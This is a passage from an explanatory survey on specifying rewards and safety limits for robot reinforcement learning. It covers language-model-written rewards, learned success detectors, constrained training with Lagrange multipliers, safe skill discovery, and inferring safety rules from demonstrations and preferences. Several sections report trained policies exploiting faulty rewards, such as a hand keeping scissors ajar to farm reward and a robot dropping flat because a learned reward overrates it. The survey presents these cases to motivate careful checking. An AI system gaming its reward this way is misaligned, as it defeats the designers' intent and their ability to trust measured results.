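Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) removed the success measure and the human comments in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. In their system, LEARN-Opt, a small language model writes its own performance measures from a description of the robot and the task. Three separately written evaluators then vote on the best reward. The researchers ran the whole search ten times for each of five simulated tasks, four of which appear below.

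| Task | Simulator's original reward | Average of ten searches | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Arm, share of time with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

On every task, the average LEARN-Opt search produced a worse reward than the one that came with the simulator. Eureka had the same problem in the same test. A user who runs one search should therefore expect worse performance than with the simulator's reward. Running ten searches still leaves the user to pick the best result, which the researchers did using measures they had written themselves. LEARN-Opt was built to work without such measures, but when the researchers supplied them from the start, its average on the ant rose to 7.01 and the spread between searches fell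 from 2.5 to 0.41.

### The cost of trying rewards

Every candidate reward needs a trained policy before anyone can judge it.

| System | What picks the best reward | Policies trained per task |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | A success measure from the benchmark | 80 per search, 400 in all |
| RF-Agent | A success measure from the benchmark | 80 or 512 |
| Reward Design Agent | Scores by a vision-language model | 20 or 40 per search |
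| Gran Turismo | Comparisons by a vision-language model | 20 per search, then longer final training |
| LEARN-Opt | Measures written by a language model | 40 per search, 400 in all |

If each policy took the 20 minutes that Rudin and colleagues needed for ANYmal, 400 policies would take five and a half days on one graphics card, and ten behaviours at 400 policies each would take eight weeks. A company with many cards could manage that, but slower simulators make the search harder. A full training run for a Gran Turismo driver takes about ten days on one large graphics processor and a dozen PlayStations, so the researchers trained each candidate for a fifth as long. Even then, 20 candidates would occupy that equipment for roughly 40 days.

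When Lee and colleagues reduced the number of candidates per round from eight to one on two test tasks, the average success rate fell from 100% to 20%.

In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this repeated training. They observed that language models often choose reward terms that sound relevant but don't lead to success. In a task with scissors, the model rewarded the hand for having them open, so the hand held them slightly ajar and kept collecting the reward. In a pot-lifting task, a reward for lifting speed was so erratic that training collapsed.

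Yang and colleagues first train many policies with randomly weighted reward terms to find which terms affect success. A language model then uses these results to drop misleading terms and write a reward in one attempt. They report that, on new tasks with similar physics, such rewards match those from repeated searches. The initial training still needs success scores, but one round can serve many later behaviours, which matters for a robot with a large repertoire.

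### Models that score images directly

A model can also act as the reward itself, instead of writing code for it. One approach uses a network that places images and sentences in the same space, and rewards the robot when its camera image lies close to the sentence "a robot crouching". Another learns from demonstrations to estimate progress, for example 0 at the start of a task, 0.5 halfway through and 1 at the end. This gives the robot feedback at every step without anyone naming the stages.

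Lee and colleagues point out that similarity scores are coarse and can be the same for very different failures. Large models also take a lot of compute to run inside a fast simulator. At the speed of Rudin and colleagues' simulator, a model that scored every step would have to process more than 120,000 images a second. A faulty formula is easier to correct than a faulty network, because an expert can find the line that causes the problem.

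These costs matter less on a real robot, which moves in real time and has no simulator to report where everything is. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ENPIRE*, had coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, build success detectors for real robot arms. People recorded a few minutes of successes and failures, labelled them, and set targets for three quantities:

- *precision*, the share of reported successes that are real
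- *recall*, the share of real successes that the detector reports
- the time the detector may take to decide

To detect whether a zip tie was fastened, the agent combined existing image-recognition tools, adjusted how they cropped the picture and tested the result on examples it could not train on. Its final program uses two cameras to check whether the strap passes through the head of the tie, because a single view can be misleading, and it answers within 150 milliseconds. For pushing a pin into a hole, the detector uses the image, the gripper's height and the force on the gripper.

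The agents also wrote routines that put the objects back after each attempt, and refined them with human feedback. An attempt failed as soon as the robot left a set safe region. The agents then improved the robots' policies without human help and reached success rates of 99% on tasks such as inserting pins and cutting a zip tie. Eight robots working in parallel mastered pin insertion in about 40 minutes, while one robot took more than an hour and a half.

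Those rates allow up to eight tries per attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy with a 44% chance of success on each try would succeed in 99% of attempts. Recovering from a failed try is useful for inserting pins, but a walking robot that falls may not get a second try.

The detector's precision also depends on how often the robot succeeds. Suppose the detector accepts every real success and 2% of failures. If half of all attempts succeed, 98% of the successes it reports are real. Early in training, when perhaps 1% of attempts succeed, only about a third of reported successes are real, so most of the rewards go to failed attempts. A detector that passes its test on a balanced set of clips can therefore be unreliable early in training.

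### Low average error, bad policy

Training makes this problem worse, because the policy learns to exploit the detector's errors. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) proves that a policy trained on a learned reward will be close to the best if the reward's average error on test data is low enough. But it also proves that for any fixed error limit above zero, there are realistic sets of test data on which a reward can meet the limit and still produce a bad policy.

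Both can be true. For example, suppose a robot can stand, crouch or drop flat on the floor, and people want it to crouch.

| Behaviour | Share of test clips | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 49.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Crouch | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Drop flat | 0.1% | 0 | 1.2 |

The learned reward is wrong only about dropping flat, so its average error is small: 0.001 × 1.2, or 0.0012. Yet the policy with the highest learned reward drops flat every time and earns a true reward of 0, the worst possible result.

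The robot can prefer dropping flat only if the errors on dropping and crouching add up to at least 1. An average error below 0.001 rules this out, as the first result guarantees. If only one test clip in a million showed the robot dropping flat, the average error would have to be below 0.000001. The threshold depends on how rare the dangerous behaviour is in the test data, so nobody can calculate it for a behaviour they haven't thought of.

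Engineers often try to limit such exploitation by penalising a policy for straying from an earlier, trusted one, but the paper proves that similar failures can remain. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should judge a learned reward by the true reward of the policy it produces, not by its error on existing data. The theorem means that a good test score can't replace checking how the trained robot behaves. It doesn't show that learned rewards usually fail, and ENPIRE's detectors worked well enough to train on.

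### Instructions instead of rewards

An operator who wants a robot to crouch may not need a reward if the controller accepts instructions in words. The instruction then replaces the behaviour label x. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and produces motor commands. Engineers usually train it to imitate demonstrations, many recorded while a person steered the robot, so the training signal is how close the model's action is to the demonstrated one. As with motion tracking, engineers collect examples instead of writing formulas.

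Xiao and colleagues tested one such model, NVIDIA's GR00T, on simulated household tasks. It did worse alone than when a coding agent combined it with other tools. The agent learned to use an ordinary motion planner to move the gripper above an object and then let GR00T take over. The same strategy helped a real robot pick up scissors and cut a zip tie.

Coding agents can also write the controller, without training a network. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, two agents reached a 95% success rate in about two hours, and a third took twice as long. On the real robot, two of the three failed because friction and the block's movements varied between trials. Here too, nobody wrote a reward for each movement, but the agents needed an automatic check of success to compare versions of their code.

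Instructions also leave out details. "Crouch under the pipe" doesn't specify how much clearance to leave or whether a knee may touch the floor. The model fills such gaps from its training data, and the operator can only find out how by watching the robot.

### Cheaper rewards, the same checking

There is a fairly strong case that language models have removed the bottleneck for a single behaviour in simulation. RF-Agent's rewards beat experts' rewards on most tasks, Reward Design Agent can correct a robot that pushes with its chest, and one sentence was enough to produce a driver that races backwards. Much stronger models have since replaced the ones used in most of these experiments. RF-Agent's results improved considerably with a better model, so newer models should write better rewards and need fewer attempts.

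A better model would still need information about what people want. Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had to set limits on collisions and time off the track to test for sportsmanship. ENPIRE's users had to decide how many false successes to accept. These decisions take much less time than tuning 20 reward weights, and people without training in reinforcement learning can make many of them. But safety depends on them more than on any other part of a specification, and a language model that makes them alone can choose a measure that doesn't capture the harm.

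The experiments also don't cover a robot with many behaviours. ROOT found rewards for a trot, a pace and a canter on the Go2, but trained a separate policy for each. If someone combined the three rewards in one controller, their scales could conflict, as those of hand-written rewards do. No search has yet scored the switches between gaits.

Checking could easily become the most time-consuming part of the work. Testing ten behaviours and the switches between them could require 30,000 runs. At ten seconds a run, a person would need 83 hours to watch them all, and would have to start again after each change to the controller. A vision-language model could check the runs instead, but someone would first have to confirm that it can detect a knee hitting the floor.

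## Who sets the safety limits when the reward is learned?

A robot penalised for causing harm will still cause it if the movement brings enough reward, whether a person or a program wrote the reward. A constraint prevents this by limiting harm regardless of the reward. To enforce the constraint, the training program raises the penalty until the robot stays within the designer's limit. Someone still has to decide what counts as harm and how much is acceptable. Several methods try to learn this from videos, sentences, demonstrations or preferences.

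### A penalty that adjusts itself

Suppose a robot gets under a pipe faster if it lets a knee hit the floor now and then. If the knee hits in a share c of its steps, the robot earns an extra 10c − 50c² for speed, and the designer subtracts λ for each contact (all these figures are invented). The robot then maximises

10c − 50c² − λc

The best choice is c = (10 − λ)/100, or no contact once λ reaches 10. Without a penalty, the knee hits the floor in 10% of steps. To reduce that to 1%, the designer has to find λ = 9. If a colleague later doubles the speed reward and leaves the penalty unchanged, contact rises to 5.5% of steps.

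Constrained training turns λ into a *Lagrange multiplier*, which the program updates after each round of training:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured contact − limit))

The step size η sets how strongly the program reacts. Here is a run with a limit of 1% and η = 120.

| Round | Multiplier | Contact | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10% | 10.8 |
| 2 | 10.8 | 0% | 9.6 |
| 3 | 9.6 | 0.4% | 8.88 |
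| 4 | 8.88 | 1.12% | 9.02 |
| 5 | 9.02 | 0.98% | 9.00 |

The first update overshoots, so the robot avoids all contact for a round. The multiplier then falls and settles near 9. If the speed reward doubles, the same rule raises the multiplier to 18 and contact returns to 1%.

In real training, the policy is still adapting to the last multiplier when the next one is set, so contact and the multiplier can swing up and down together. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller from engineering that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. This reduces the swings in simulation, but nobody has yet tried it on a real robot.

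In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to find fixed penalty weights by search. A simulated video-game character had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying out of lava 99% of the time and keeping some energy 99% of the time. They tried seven weights for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward.

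| Requirements | Training runs | Runs that met them and reached the goal well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

Good weights may lie between the seven values they tried, but a finer search would take even more runs.

Roy and colleagues instead give each requirement its own multiplier and a limit on how often an event may happen, so a designer can write "in lava at most 1% of the time" without a trial run to find out what costs are typical. If a requirement takes a long time to learn, its multiplier can grow so large that training becomes unstable. They therefore scale the multipliers and the weight on the main reward so that they add up to 1. This can leave the main task with almost no weight, so they also suggest treating success at the task as another constraint.

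Automatic multipliers remove a lot of tuning for a robot with many behaviours. Each behaviour needs its own multiplier for each limit because, as the first section's example showed, safe walking can hide an unsafe crouch in a shared average. Ten behaviours with three limits each need 30 multipliers, far too many to find by search, but the program can adjust them all. An expert still has to define the three costs, choose the limits and decide on exceptions, such as knee contact during a crawl.

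### Single moments and the working robot

A single multiplier for a whole behaviour limits only how unsafe the behaviour is on average. Keeping the robot safe at every moment calls for a multiplier that depends on its situation. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a planning method for self-driving cars, a network learns such a multiplier. A value of zero means that the current state is safe, a finite positive value means that the car is at the edge of safety, and an infinite value means that no action can keep it safe. In practice, any value above a threshold that the designers chose counts as infinite. *EigenSafe* (2025) also notes that the multiplier should in theory vary with state and action, but in its tests a single number grew large enough to enforce the constraints.

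A learned multiplier can be wrong about a state that training rarely visited, so it doesn't guarantee safety there. A stronger approach is to check each action before the robot takes it and replace any action that would lead to harm. That check depends on how accurately it predicts what the action will do, and it needs a definition of harm too.

The multiplier also rises only after harm has occurred. In the run above, the knee hit the floor in 10% of the first round's steps. On hardware, that could break the robot before the multiplier has risen. The multiplier is normally not used after training, and the robot keeps whatever behaviour it has learned.

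*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adjusts a penalty multiplier between attempts during deployment. It caps the multiplier at the largest tested value that keeps the average return above 75% of its unpenalised level. The tests cover simulated navigation and running. On the training tasks, the multiplier peaked at 25% to 46% of the cap on average, usually within the first three attempts, and then slowly declined.

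The cap keeps the agent from giving up on its task, but it lets a large enough reward outweigh the penalty again. Raising the multiplier for a robot's second attempt also can't prevent it from injuring someone on the first.

### Steering skill discovery away from harm

Skill discovery makes these questions harder, because nobody knows in advance which behaviours the robot will find. URSA's designers specified which states were safe, and Cathomen and colleagues wrote a style reward with a contact penalty. Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2023) also use written constraints in *Safety-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*. Their robot arm discovers manipulation skills that satisfy the constraints, and an operator can then steer it safely by choosing and combining skills, with no further training. In an earlier workshop paper, *Safety-Guaranteed Skill Discovery for Robot Manipulation Tasks*, the same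 team explained that discovery encourages energetic, exploratory movement, so a large share of the skills can be dangerous.

The user has to write each constraint as a formula before discovery begins. Hussonnois and colleagues criticise this reliance on prior knowledge and prefer to ask people for feedback as behaviours appear.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Do's and Don'ts*, replace the formula with eight short videos, four of wanted behaviour and four of unwanted behaviour. A network learns to tell the two kinds apart from pairs of neighbouring frames. Its output, p, is close to 1 for wanted movement and close to 0 for unwanted movement, and it multiplies METRA's reward:

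r = p × (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z

A step that would earn 0.8 under METRA therefore earns 0.72 if p is 0.9, but only 0.04 if p is 0.05. In simulation, a quadruped trained with METRA mostly rolled along the ground. With videos of running as the good examples and random movement as the bad ones, the quadruped ran upright, in more directions than the videos showed. Training on the good examples alone didn't work.

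Kim, Lee and colleagues also tested hand-written scores in place of the network. To teach a half-cheetah to run without flipping, they used a run reward minus a flip reward. This failed because running sometimes tilts the body enough to trigger the flip penalty, so the robot lost reward for the movement it was supposed to learn. But when the task was to stay out of a hazardous zone, a hand-written score of 1 for safe ground and 0 for the hazard did better than the videos. The flip result shows that a fixed mixture of two rewards is hard to balance. A written limit on flipping might still work, but they didn't test one with its own multiplier.

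The videos must also show the same kind of robot in the same setting, so footage of running requires a robot that can already run.

*Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) presents FoG, a method that needs only a sentence to set the safety limit. FoG has a language model write a score that is 1 for acceptable states and 0 for the rest. For a half-cheetah that must not flip, the model limited the angle of the robot's front tip to 1.57 radians, or 90 degrees. If the robot has only camera images, an image-and-text model checks whether each image is closer to "agent stands normally" or "agent flips over". With camera images, METRA flipped in over 70% of attempts and the video method in more than 35%, while FoG flipped least of all the methods that moved around widely. The video method's network had learned to tell good from bad by the colour of the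 ground, so it gave high scores to flips it hadn't seen before.

The FoG experiments also included forbidden areas, and a hand-written score again did best. FoG had to describe these areas by floor colour, with sentences such as "ground is blue", because the images contained no other sign of where the robot was. A user of such a system has to find something visible that marks the hazard.

Both methods multiply the discovery reward by a score, which can let the robot gain reward by repeating a loop. METRA's rewards normally cancel over a round trip. But if the score is 0 while the robot is upside down, it can collect reward by walking out upright, then roll back upside down without losing any. On the open floors in these experiments, continuing in one direction yields more reward. In a small room, repeating the loop could yield more than walking to the wall and stopping, so the score would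 encourage the upside-down movement it is meant to discourage.

In *COLLIE*, a person labels short stretches of behaviour as good, neutral or bad while the robot learns. A new state gets a weight between 0 and 2, depending on how close it is to labelled states on METRA's map. The program selects the least familiar behaviours for labelling first, which reduces the number of labels needed. But a person can mark a fall as bad only after the robot has fallen. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) includes people's preferences through a weighted term, and a negative weight could produce skills that go against human values.

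### Leaving everything else alone

None of these methods would protect a cup of coffee that nobody had mentioned. Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen (2025), in *Focused Skill Discovery*, approach the problem from the other side. Each skill has a target, such as the position of a tool, and the robot loses reward for changing anything else:

reward = reward for changing the target − penalty for other changes

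They define a skill's side effects as the expected number of other variables that differ between its start and its end.

An earlier method, DUSDi, tried to keep the other variables from revealing which skill was running. Colaço Carr and colleagues explain the flaw with a robot arm next to a cup of coffee. If every skill knocks the cup over, the spilled cup doesn't reveal which skill was running, so the skills satisfy the objective despite the spill.

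In one of their grid worlds, an agent had to gather resources without trampling plants. The researchers then changed the task reward so that it no longer accounted for the plants. Agents with focused skills still avoided them, while agents with other skills trampled them to earn the reward. In another world, where the agent tracked mud across the floor, focused skills failed without the side-effect penalty and did slightly worse when the penalty was too strong.

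The designer still has to list the variables, though not every possible harm. The plants were safe because the program kept a variable for each one. In Bharadhwaj's example, the robot would still spill water on the electronics if no variable recorded whether they were dry. The definition also compares only the start and the end, so it doesn't count a knee that strikes the floor and lifts again. A legged robot can't change its position without moving its joints, so someone also has to decide which changes are part of the job.

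### Limits inferred from what people avoid

People often follow safety rules without stating them. A program can look for these rules in demonstrations by comparing the route a person took with the route that earns the most reward for the task. If people repeatedly give up reward to avoid something, avoiding it may be a constraint. Demonstrations of several tasks help rule out other explanations, as in this invented example.

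| Errand | On the shortest route | What the person did |
|---|---|---|
| To the sofa | Rug and cable | Went around both |
| To the door | Rug | Walked across it |
| To the kitchen | Cable | Went around it |

After the first errand, the forbidden object could be the rug, the cable or both. The second errand shows that the rug is allowed, and the third suggests that the cable is forbidden. All three people also stayed away from the staircase, but only because no errand led past it. If the program forbids every place that nobody visited, the robot can hardly move, but if it forbids only the places people went out of their way to avoid, the robot may fall down the stairs.

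The comparison also requires knowing what each person was trying to do. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) points out that methods of this kind usually assume that the program is given the reward the demonstrators were pursuing. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (2023) addresses the case where that reward is unknown.

Demonstrations also show little about how bad a harm is. If going around the cable takes three extra steps, each with a penalty of 1, the detour shows only that the person gives crossing the cable a penalty above 3. The person would take the same route whether the penalty was 4 for a loose cable or 4 million for a live wire.

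*Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events* (Hanslope and Aitchison, 2023) proposes using signs of carefulness, since people slow down when a mistake could be disastrous. In the paper's grid world, a player walks beside a cliff and chooses a level of care for each move. At level c, the move goes as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−c), and more care loses the player more points.

For example, suppose that every failed move ends in a fall and that the player loses 1 point for each level of care. Each extra level halves the risk, so it is worth adding as long as it reduces the expected loss from falls by more than 1 point. A player who expects to lose 10 points in a fall stops at level 3, and one who expects to lose 1,000 stops at level 9. An observer who sees a player stop at level 9 can infer that the player expects a fall to lose them between 512 and 1,024 points.

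A standard method without carefulness found the cliff from 10,000 simulated attempts but greatly underestimated its penalty. With carefulness, 100 simulated attempts were enough to recover the penalty's severity. Estimates from ten rounds played by one of the researchers also showed a severe penalty but varied considerably. The two methods differed in other ways, so carefulness may not explain the whole gap.

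The players in this game set their carefulness directly. A robot would have to infer a person's carefulness, perhaps from how slowly they move, but people also slow down when they are tired or unsure of the way. And an expert who passes a dangerous machine every day may no longer slow down near it.

### Shared rules among people who want different things

Lin and Brown look for safety rules in preferences. Their users have different aims but agree on what is unsafe, like drivers who have different destinations and all want to avoid a crash. Each user compares pairs of clips, and the reward behind the choices has two parts:

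user's reward = reward for that user's own aim + shared safety reward

The shared part is −K for every unsafe action and 0 otherwise. Lin and Brown prove that all users prefer every safe clip to every unsafe one if

K > 2L × (largest size of the user's own reward per step)

where L is the number of steps in a clip. The factor of two covers the worst case. With L = 100 and rewards between −1 and 1, a safe clip can score as low as −100, and an unsafe one can earn 100 before its penalty. The safe clip wins for certain only if −100 is greater than 100 − K, so K must exceed 200. With unlimited data, a single reward learned from everyone's choices then ranks all safe clips above all unsafe ones.

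This is a strong condition because it means users would never accept an unsafe action, however much progress it brought. That is plausible for injuring a person but not for scraping a knee. The experiments used K = 10 with clips of 16 or 64 steps, but the theorem requires K to exceed 32 or 128 respectively, even if rewards never exceed 1, so some unsafe clips could still win comparisons. Lin and Brown found that larger penalties harmed exploration.

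Even when the learned reward ranks safety correctly, it also reflects the users' own aims. Suppose 80% of the data comes from people who like slow movement best and fast movement least, and 20% from people with the opposite taste. A reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry model ranks each clip by how often it would beat the others. On average, a slow clip beats 1.6 of the other two, a medium clip beats 1 and a fast clip beats 0.4, so the learned ranking is the same as the majority's.

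Lin and Brown prove that this always happens once one group's share is large enough. For three clips with no ties, any share above two thirds suffices. Adding this learned reward to a new task that calls for speed makes the robot safer but slower.

They therefore combine skills instead of rewards. A network infers a user's aim from 16 of that user's comparisons and encodes it as a short code. For each code, the program trains a policy that behaves as such a user would like. A second policy then learns a new task by choosing codes from moment to moment, using a reward that doesn't include safety. It can't change the underlying policies, so it can choose only among behaviours that users have, in effect, approved.

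If every underlying policy is optimal, any mixture of them is safe. If each falls short of optimal by at most δ and a run uses m of them, the expected number of violations is at most mδ/K. With δ = 5 and m = 4, this bound is 2 violations per run when K = 10 and 0.1 when K = 200.

The first result assumes that a safe way to continue always exists, but a walking robot can switch skills in a position from which it can't avoid falling. Switching can also break a limit on total cost, even when each skill stays within that limit. Lin and Brown describe two skills, one with a cost of 1 at the first step and the other with a cost of 1 at the second. Each stays within a total of 1, but a robot that switches from the first skill to the second after one step reaches 2.

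The method was tested on six simulated tasks. In one, a ball had to reach targets without touching hazards, and in another, an ant had to stay under a speed limit. In the table, a task score of 1 equals the score of a method that knows the true safety rule, and a safety cost of 1 equals the safety cost of training on the task reward alone.

| Training signal for the new task | Task score | Safety cost |
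|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward and the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from comparisons about safety only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Task reward plus a reward learned from mixed comparisons, equally weighted | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Combined skills, first version | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Combined skills, second version | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Combining skills removed nearly all the harm and lost little of the task score. It was weakest with the ball and its randomly placed hazards, where 17% of the harm remained in the first version and 7% in the second. When one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others, the skill methods' results hardly changed, but the method of adding rewards together, averaged over ten weightings, became less effective (from 1.07 to 0.93) and less safe (from 0.35 to 0.45).

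Asking people directly about safety did slightly better than combining skills. A team that can collect comparisons specifically about safety may not need to extract safety from mixed comparisons.

Randomly flipping some of the preference labels made safety worse but barely changed task performance. Using less data had a similar effect. A team that tracks only task success could therefore miss the loss of safety.

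A program supplied all the comparisons, using rewards that included a hand-written safety rule. The experiments show that the method can recover a rule that someone has already written, but not that real people's choices contain such a rule. Collecting the data from people would also be slow. The program supplied 80,000 comparisons for each type of user, which would take people 67 hours at the three seconds per answer that Hussonnois and colleagues needed for simple pictures.

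Real users will also disagree about safety. Lin and Brown consider users who count the same harms but tolerate different amounts. The only limit that holds for all of them is the most permissive one. If three users would accept 0, 1 and 5 knee contacts in a run, a method that looks for agreement would set the limit at 5. An expert could instead choose 0 for a robot that works near children.

### Written limits and harms that are hard to write

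People can read and test a written limit before the robot moves. An engineer can check whether FoG's 90-degree rule covers backward flips and try it on recorded poses. After an accident, the team can change one number and know what it has changed. The video network's reliance on floor colour was much harder to spot because it was not written anywhere in the code. Hand-written scores also did best at keeping robots out of forbidden areas in both studies that tested them. For harms that a robot can measure, such as excessive force, torque or tilt, there is little reason to learn the limit from examples.

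Other harms are hard to put into a formula. Hanslope and Aitchison argue that in realistic settings it may be impossible to clearly specify a reward that covers outcomes such as injuring a person. A robot's sensors measure forces and distances, but whether a push hurts someone also depends on who they are and how they are standing. A designer can't forbid all contact with people if the robot has to help someone out of a chair. Examples and preferences may capture these distinctions better than a formula.

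Engineers can combine the two by letting a learned detector supply the cost while an expert sets the limit. The expert then has to allow for the detector's errors. If the detector misses half of all harmful contacts and raises no false alarms, a robot can appear to meet a 1% limit while making harmful contact 2% of the time. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of harmless steps, even a robot that never causes harm can't meet the limit. Training can also teach the robot to exploit the detector's misses, so the expert has to measure the error rate again on the trained robot, for each behaviour, using examples of harm that weren't used to build the detector.
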